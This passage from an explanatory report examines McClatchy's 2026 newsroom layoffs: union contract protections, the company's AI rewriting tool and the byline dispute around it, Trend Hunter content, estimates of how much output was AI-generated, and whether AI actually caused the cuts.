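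The right to recall is also narrow. McClatchy can't hire someone new for a vacated job until it has offered the job to the person it laid off, but it doesn't have to fill the job. If a paper permanently drops its city hall beat, the right to recall doesn't help the reporter who covered it.

Other California papers may have similar terms. The Pacific Media Workers Guild's *Agreement* (2022) for The Fresno Bee refers to clauses on rehiring, reductions in force and layoff notice, with the same numbers as Modesto's. A passage about hiring in the Modesto contract names The Sacramento Bee, so the negotiators probably reused language from Sacramento.

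In the Carolinas, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2023) for The Charlotte Observer has separate articles on layoff and recall and on severance. The guild's contracts for The State and for The Island Packet and Beaufort Gazette do too. All three were due to expire in 2025, and it's unclear whether the two sides renewed them. Even if they didn't, American labor law generally keeps pay and benefit terms in force while a union and employer negotiate a new contract, though it gives less protection to the right to arbitrate new disputes.

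### What laid-off staff received

The Kansas City Star's contract guaranteed severance, but many of those laid off were fairly new and would get "maybe four weeks pay", according to a post by former Star reporter Mike Hendricks on Tony's Kansas City. Hendricks is the only known source, but the figure is plausible because it matches the minimum in Modesto.

Under Modesto's formula, someone earning $52,000 a year would get $4,000 before tax after two years or less at the paper, $20,000 after ten years, and $26,000 after 13 or more. The Charlotte Observer's two investigative reporters, who had been there less than a year, would have received the minimum if their contract used that formula. A formula based on length of service protects veterans best, but even a 27-year veteran would get no more than half a year's pay.

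Notice periods also varied. The last working days were 11 October in Boise and 9 October in Tacoma. These dates fit a requirement of four weeks' notice, though McClatchy may have chosen them for other reasons. Lexington's staff got only two weeks. They had a guild representative in the newsroom, but it isn't clear whether a contract was in force or what notice it required. The company could also have paid them for additional weeks, as Modesto's contract allows.

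### What a union would have to prove about AI

The Washington and Idaho contracts bar McClatchy from using AI to replace staff. Sacramento's contract says that introducing AI cannot "directly" lead to layoffs, according to Ariane Lange, a Sacramento Bee reporter. She told Columbia Journalism Review that the word "directly" leaves a lot of wiggle room. An arbitrator would decide a case on the clauses' exact wording, but only summaries of them are public.

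Suppose a paper lays off its courts reporter because revenue is falling, then four months later starts using AI to write stories from court filings. In Boise or Tacoma, the guild could argue that AI had replaced the reporter, whatever the reason for the layoff. It would need to show that the reporter used to write such stories and that AI now wrote them. McClatchy might answer that the new stories were a different product, or that a union member controlled the tool.

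In Sacramento, the guild would also have to show that introducing the tool caused the layoff. A budget showing that the company cut the reporter's salary to pay for the software would be strong evidence. The four-month gap would help the company's case, as would proof that falling revenue prompted the layoff. If AI only made it easier to manage without the reporter, McClatchy could argue that the connection was indirect.

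Even the Washington and Idaho clause doesn't require McClatchy to keep covering a subject. If the Tacoma paper stops reporting on city hall, nothing has replaced the reporter. The northwestern papers lost about a third of their union members, in line with the 30% to 40% reported for unionized staff across the chain, so their stronger AI terms evidently didn't protect them from the layoffs.

A guild in Washington or Idaho might find it easier to use the rule that AI can't do members' work unless members control it. The guild could compare published AI stories with records of who worked on them, and it wouldn't have to prove why anyone lost a job. An arbitrator who agreed with the guild might order the company to stop the practice, but laid-off staff would not necessarily get their jobs back.

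The Modesto and Fresno contracts also entitle union members to any work or equipment that "supplants" what they do now. The union could argue that this covers AI writing tools. If it won, members would have the right to operate the tools, but McClatchy could still decide how many members to employ.

Other AI provisions are even weaker. Many contracts require advance notice of new technology, normally 30 days, according to Mills Rodrigo. The Modesto contract expressly preserves the company's right to install whatever technology it likes, so the union has a month to object or prepare but can't refuse. Bryan Clark, the Statesman columnist and a member of the Idaho guild, told Columbia Journalism Review in January that the Miami Herald has an AI policy that McClatchy "can change anytime they like".

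### Union action since September

The Idaho guild's request for information is the only known formal union step since the layoffs. A week after the announcement, Clark said the guild was watching for any attempt to replace union work with AI and would go to arbitration "very quickly" if it found one. There are no reports of a grievance, arbitration case or labor board charge over the September layoffs, or of McClatchy recalling anyone or reversing a cut.

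This is only weak evidence that the unions did nothing. Grievances are private unless one side publicizes them, and they can take a long time. Modesto's contract allows 35 days for each of eight steps, from raising the complaint to trying to agree on an arbitrator. If both sides used all that time, a grievance over the 10 September layoffs wouldn't reach an arbitrator until mid-June 2027. The union has to raise a complaint within 35 days of learning about the problem, so the deadline for the layoffs themselves would have been 15 October. If McClatchy began using AI for a former reporter's work in December, that would be a new event with its own deadline.

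Before the layoffs, five McClatchy unions, in Miami, Sacramento, Kansas City, Idaho and Washington, filed grievances over the introduction of the AI tool. They said the company hadn't given the notice their contracts required, Columbia Journalism Review reported. The outcome is not publicly known. A win for the unions might establish that McClatchy broke its contracts, but the grievances were not about layoffs.

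The new contracts may also have made another walkout harder. In May, the Washington guild could strike because its old contract had expired. American unions usually agree not to strike while a contract is in force, and Modesto's contract has an article on strikes and lockouts. If the Washington and Idaho contracts also bar strikes, their members had given up the right to strike by September.

### Staff without a union

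Employees at McClatchy papers without a union had none of these contract rights. In the states where McClatchy publishes, an employer can generally dismiss someone without a union contract for any reason except an illegal one, such as racial discrimination. Federal law doesn't require severance pay, and it generally requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs. Even the Miami Herald had only 25 layoffs, by Columbia Journalism Review's count.

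McClatchy may still have given non-union staff notice and severance under its own policies. It hasn't published those terms, and no account describes what anyone at these papers received, if the company laid off anyone there. It's also unclear what most of the editors and managers who lost their jobs at unionized papers received.

In Bellingham, union member Jack Belcher was due to stay for a month after the announcement, while Rachel Showalter, who may not have been in the guild, left after about two weeks. If the contract did not cover Showalter, it may have given Belcher about two extra weeks of work. But Showalter could also have chosen to leave early or received pay in place of notice.

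## Whether AI explains the cuts

AI probably contributed to McClatchy's layoffs by drawing readers away from its websites, but there is little evidence that it took over the work of the people who lost their jobs. The company's main newsroom AI tool rewrites existing articles, so it depends on reporters for its material. Some of the money saved may have gone to AI, but McClatchy is not known to have published its AI spending.

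### The content scaling agent

In early 2026 McClatchy began introducing a tool called the content scaling agent, or CSA, in its newsrooms. It runs on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and turns a reporter's article into several others. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes the process, drawing on screenshots and on accounts of a staff meeting on 17 March:

1. An editor or reporter imports one or more articles from a McClatchy website.
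2. That person picks up to five target audiences for the new versions.
3. The tool drafts the versions, which run from 200 to 1,500 words and follow the newsroom's style guide.
4. A journalist reviews each draft before publication.
5. The paper attaches a byline and, in most cases, a note saying that it used AI.

The tool can also produce a bulleted summary for newsletters and social media, a script for a short video, or an explainer worded to do well on Google. In April, for example, the Miami Herald published a story of nearly 1,100 words about the supermarket chain Publix, which was considering removing the scales that customers have used for decades to weigh themselves. Eight days later it ran a 212-word version in bullet points, with a link to the original.

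Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, told the March meeting, "We need more stories and we need more inventory." Inventory is the industry's word for advertising space it can sell. Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that a negotiator for McClatchy made a different case to the Sacramento Bee's guild, writing that the tool would let journalists spend more time on original reporting and less on making alternate versions by hand.

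That argument works only if journalists were making such versions before. If they mostly weren't, the tool gives them more articles to check without reducing their existing work. Several McClatchy journalists described it that way to Mark Keierleber, then a reporter at Straight Arrow News, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*.

In April the Bee used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against a politician, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The reporters on the original story had reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. The Bee removed the sentence but published no correction. Greg Farmer, the executive who later explained the layoffs to staff, told Columbia Journalism Review that an editor had found it unclear which anonymous witness the statement came from.

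Other versions were accurate but gave readers almost no useful information. A Centre Daily Times reporter had written that a military museum in Pennsylvania would stay closed for renovation until the following year. The tool's version, aimed at people searching for something to do on Memorial Day weekend, said the museum was still closed.

### The byline dispute

Staff at The Sacramento Bee learned about the tool on 20 March, when editors asked some of them to work on its output. A week later, 31 of the 35 members of the paper's union told management they would withhold their bylines from anything the tool produced, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. CapRadio (2026), a Sacramento public radio station, put the number at more than 30 of 40 journalists, a total that probably includes some people outside the union.

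Ariane Lange, the union's vice chair, called the tool "a betrayal of the public's trust". Lange, who has interviewed victims of domestic violence and sexual assault, did not want to tell such people that their accounts might go into a chatbot. The Bee's contract let reporters refuse a byline in advance, and on 1 April its executive editor, Chris Fusco, confirmed that the paper would respect that right.

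Refusing a byline did not stop the company from using the article. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, had told the March meeting, "We have every right to use their work." Vetter said an editor could put their own name on the new version, and that reporters whose contracts gave them no way to remove their bylines would have to keep them. The labels therefore varied from paper to paper. These are the ones TheWrap found in April:

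| Paper | Label on stories made with the tool |
|---|---|
| Miami Herald | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| The Sacramento Bee | "Edited by" a top editor and "produced with AI assistance", with a further note at the end |
| Centre Daily Times | "Reporting by" the reporter and "produced with AI assistance" |
| The Wichita Eagle and The News & Observer | The reporter's usual byline, on drafts the reporter had substantially rewritten |

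Nelson said the company needed reporters' names on the stories to show "authority" to Google. Meanwhile, McClatchy was making its use of AI less visible. On 7 April the tool stopped automatically adding a disclaimer to its Google-oriented explainers, so journalists had to insert one themselves. The same month, McClatchy removed its AI guidelines from the Herald's website.

By late April the unions in Miami, Sacramento and Kansas City had also filed their grievances over the tool's introduction.

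McClatchy also faces an unconfirmed allegation that it cut staff at The Fresno Bee because they had opposed AI. Nelson's warning in March that "defiant" journalists would fall behind gives the allegation some plausibility. But opposition to the tool was so common that layoffs made for any reason would have hit many opponents. In Sacramento, almost nine in ten union members had signed the letter. American labor law forbids punishing employees for protesting together about their working conditions, so a union with good evidence would have strong reason to file a charge, but none is known to have filed one over the Fresno cuts.

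### Trend Hunter

McClatchy's sites also carry AI-assisted material that doesn't start with a local reporter. Much of it comes from Trend Hunter, a company McClatchy bought in 2024 that uses AI to spot consumer trends and sells reports about them. Mills Rodrigo reports that since the purchase, articles on dubious health trends credited to Trend Hunter staff have appeared across the chain's websites.

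Trend Hunter also has an online shop. It sells products including a $249 red light therapy cap that is supposed to regrow hair and a $34.99 "magic mushroom" coffee, according to Keierleber, and McClatchy papers have promoted its products on social media. McClatchy also uses Trend Hunter to sell advertising. *Unlock Business Growth with AI-Powered Solutions*, a McClatchy page for potential advertisers, presents the partnership as a way to find customers and streamline operations.

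None of this does the job of a city hall or schools reporter. It could still affect those reporters' jobs, because a health-trend article costs little to produce and can run in every paper in the chain. A manager who judges articles by visits per dollar would find it hard to justify sending someone to a zoning hearing.

### How much of the output was AI-generated

Straight Arrow News estimated in 2026 that AI-generated content made up as much as 20% of the articles at the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star. *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Straight Arrow News used Originality.ai, a program that judges from a text's wording how likely it is that AI wrote it. It applies the figure to McClatchy's newspapers generally, but Mills Rodrigo ties it to the Herald and the Star, which is the safer reading.

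Even for those two, 20% is the top of a range. The journalist Dan Margolies quoted an estimate of 12% for the Star from June to August, which also came from an AI-detection company. If both numbers come from the same analysis, the 20% is probably for Miami.

AI detectors miss some AI-written articles and wrongly flag some human-written ones, and the false alarms matter most when AI articles are a small minority. Suppose a paper publishes 1,000 articles, of which AI wrote 100. A detector that catches 90 of those but also flags 5% of the 900 human-written ones would flag 135 articles, or 13.5% instead of 10%. Articles that a reporter drafted and AI edited, or the reverse, are even harder to classify.

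*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a national study, used a different detector, Pangram, and found that about 9% of newly published articles were partly or fully AI-generated. The share was higher at smaller local papers and in certain ownership groups. The two McClatchy papers may therefore be well above average, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the detectors differ. In a manual check of 100 flagged articles, only five disclosed the use of AI, so even with inconsistent labels, McClatchy disclosed more than most papers did.

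The Star estimate covers the months before the layoffs, when AI articles were already a substantial part of at least one paper's output. The presence of AI articles on the site in October therefore can't by itself show that AI had replaced any of the laid-off reporters.

### Project Catalyst

On 6 November, eight weeks after the layoffs, McClatchy's executives told employees in an online town hall that the company's survival depended on rebuilding it around AI. Keierleber's account is the main source for what they said.

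Chief operating officer Jeff Dorsey presented the plan, Project Catalyst, as an "AI-native operating model". It would put AI agents into employees' daily work. These are programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. He said the aim was to take "repeated tasks off of humans" and to automate "non-core as well as core functions". Abu-Fadel reports that McClatchy already runs about a dozen AI tools. Some predict which subscribers are likely to cancel, forecast revenue or look for potential advertisers, and the company also uses AI in legal review and finance.

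Executives also presented four new websites, all supported by Trend Hunter:

- Crime Hunter covers true crime.
- Saltwater South is about life on the southern coast.
- Camp & Country is for people interested in the outdoors.
- Student Section is for college sports fans.

The sites feature AI-generated articles and sponsored content. Patrick Stiegman, a former digital executive at ESPN, will run a "Content Innovation Lab" to supply this material.

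Local news got little attention. Kristine Sherred, who chairs the Washington guild, said journalists wondered "why we were even invited". Chief executive Tony Hunter argued that trusted local brands give McClatchy an advantage and that the market will keep rewarding credible content, but those brands built their reputations on local reporting, much of which the company had just cut.

The plan is evidence of what McClatchy wanted by November. Companies rarely draw up a restructuring this large in eight weeks, so executives may well have been working on it when they chose whom to lay off. But no published document or recording connects the two decisions, and Dorsey's phrase "core functions" could refer to selling subscriptions or closing the accounts as easily as to reporting.

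### Did AI take over the laid-off journalists' work?

At a meeting in mid-December 2025, McClatchy executives described plans for AI that led some union leaders to believe the company was preparing to replace journalists, according to Korach (2026) in *McClatchy's Machine Mindset*. The company had closed its Washington bureau and its breaking-news operation in November. Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?* reports that at a town hall earlier in 2026, executives warned reluctant journalists to embrace AI-written articles or see their jobs disappear.

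The CSA also produced four of the company's five most-read articles in April, Keierleber told What's New in Publishing. An executive might conclude from this that the company could keep its traffic with fewer writers.

Most of the jobs McClatchy cut, though, involved work the tool doesn't do, such as photographing a high school game, reading a new court filing or persuading a police officer to talk. With fewer reported articles, the tool also has less to rewrite. Other AI systems could draft a story from the recording of a council meeting, but there are no reports of McClatchy using one to cover the beats it dropped.

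A few of the lost jobs were closer to what AI already does. The Miami Herald's audience team promoted articles in newsletters and on social media, and the CSA writes summaries for both. El Nuevo Herald's translator translated articles, which AI models can also do. If AI replaced anyone in September, it was most likely people in jobs like these. No account describes how the Miami papers now handle this work.

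The pattern of cuts doesn't suggest replacement either. If AI were taking over reporters' jobs, the papers that used it most should have been able to cut the most people. The Miami Herald was among the first to get the CSA and lost about a quarter of its newsroom. The Idaho Statesman, which was not using the tool in early April, lost about half of its journalists below the rank of editor, one of McClatchy's deepest cuts. The comparison is rough, because the papers' finances may have differed and the Statesman may have received the tool over the summer, though its staff would have had little time to learn to rely on it.

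The Herald's earlier experiments don't show AI displacing reporters on a large scale. Since 2021 it has used a bot to write up home sales, a narrow task with standardized data. In 2025 it hired an "AI-assisted reporter" to oversee machine-written material, but by July 2026 that person was simply reporting on real estate, a Herald employee told Mills Rodrigo.

Newer evidence from the Northwest points more toward replacement. McClatchy now requires reporters at the Statesman and its four Washington papers to use its AI tool, according to *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers* (Buchanan, 8 December 2026). The unions say that the tool has made errors and that the requirement violates their contracts. The last of the laid-off staff at these papers had left only about eight weeks earlier. If the remaining reporters use the tool to publish as many articles as before,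 AI will have made up for the lost output but not for the lost reporting.

### Did the cuts pay for AI?

In the spring before the layoffs, the Idaho Statesman's union authorized a strike with 90% of its workers in support, and said McClatchy's AI spending was coming at the expense of fair wages, according to The Washington Times (2026). A week after the layoffs, Lange told Columbia Journalism Review that McClatchy had made "huge investments" in AI products. Mills Rodrigo likewise contrasts the lost jobs with the company's spending on AI.

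This argument has some merit, since McClatchy chose to spend money on buying Trend Hunter, developing the CSA and launching four websites while it shrinks its newsrooms. But none of the critics says how much it spent, and the total could be anywhere from a small fraction of the newsroom savings to more than all of them. Software that summarizes existing articles may not be expensive to run. Buying a company can be, but McClatchy bought Trend Hunter two years before the September 2026 layoffs.

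McClatchy also had uses for the savings other than AI. Executives had told staff that revenue was down $34 million from the year before. Even at the generous estimate of $9.5 million a year in lost salaries, the layoffs would have covered less than a third of that shortfall. Joe Settineri, the chief financial officer, told the November meeting that debt payments already took up much of the company's profitability, and compared the debt to a mortgage: "we have to pay it down or you lose the house".

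Settineri added that the existing business had to be stable before the AI projects could succeed. By that account, the cuts came first because the company needed them anyway, though they would also have helped to sustain the AI projects. Without the company's budget, it is impossible to tell whether money saved on salaries in Tacoma went to interest payments or to a website about camping.

What's New in Publishing reported that McClatchy defended itself over the summer by saying it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier. If so, the company was adding reporters while investing in AI, so the AI spending did not by itself force it to cut jobs. But the figure may have included vacancies, and the September layoffs removed more than twice that many jobs.

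### Did AI search cause the losses?

Hunter blamed AI for some of McClatchy's troubles well before the layoffs. At the town hall earlier in 2026, which Straight Arrow reported on, Hunter said changes at Google had cut traffic to the chain's websites by 40%. Google now often puts an AI-written summary above its search results, and many people read it without clicking through to the articles it draws on. Others skip Google and ask a chatbot. Hunter attributed about half of the decline to the summaries and about half to chatbots.

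A newspaper that loses visits also loses advertising and, later, subscriptions, so the mechanism is believable. It doesn't depend on how McClatchy used its own AI tools, and other publishers report similar losses.

Hunter's figures are rough, though. Two successive falls of 20% amount to a fall of 36%, not 40%, and a fall in search traffic reduces total traffic by the same percentage only if nearly all visitors come from search. Hunter also had a reason to stress Google's part, because McClatchy had sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, in January, accusing it of rigging the online advertising market. Google says its AI features give people a useful overview and prominently display links to other sites.

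The timing is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Farmer justified the layoffs with a 41% fall in revenue from readers, apparently over the five years to mid-2026. Google didn't introduce its AI summaries to American users generally until May 2024. If revenue fell at a steady rate, it was already down about 27% by then, and roughly a third of the total decline came afterward. The decline may have been steeper toward the end, and chatbots arrived somewhat earlier than the summaries. But print readers were leaving throughout, as they had been for many years, and AI search can't account for most of that.

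AI search probably contributed more to the cuts than McClatchy's own AI did. It hurt an already weak business while the company had debts to pay. It also helps explain why managers wanted the CSA, since they hoped that more articles, written to suit Google, would win back some of the lost visits.

McClatchy may have picked the wrong remedy. Google advises publishers to offer original work that people can't find elsewhere, and a rewritten version of a recent article is almost the opposite. Keierleber told What's New in Publishing that the AI stories seemed to bring "cheap clicks" without the loyalty that makes readers subscribe. Consistent with that view, McClatchy was losing digital subscribers while these stories did well, although it could have lost more without the traffic.

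### The insider's denial

Farmer's memo attributed the layoffs to weak subscriber interest. An unnamed insider told The New York Times that they were not about AI but about "business performance in some areas". No one else close to the decision is known to have spoken about AI's part in it.

This person was in a position to know, but also had reasons to deny that AI caused the layoffs. Some of the union contracts restrict laying off or replacing workers because of AI, so an admission could have helped the guilds in arbitration. And a company about to ask its remaining journalists to work with AI would not want them to think their colleagues had lost their jobs because of it.

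The denial, if true, means that McClatchy didn't lay people off because software could do their work. AI search could still have hurt "business performance", and executives could still have hoped to spend part of the savings on AI later. The words "in some areas" suggest that executives looked at the results of particular papers or kinds of coverage, which would help to explain why the cuts were so uneven.

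Months before the layoffs, the writer Ernie Smith argued in *The Scapegoat* (2026) that people were driving the changes at McClatchy and that AI was getting the blame. That applies to the layoffs too. Falling traffic may have forced McClatchy to save money, but the company chose to cut Tacoma's city hall reporter while preparing a website for college sports fans.
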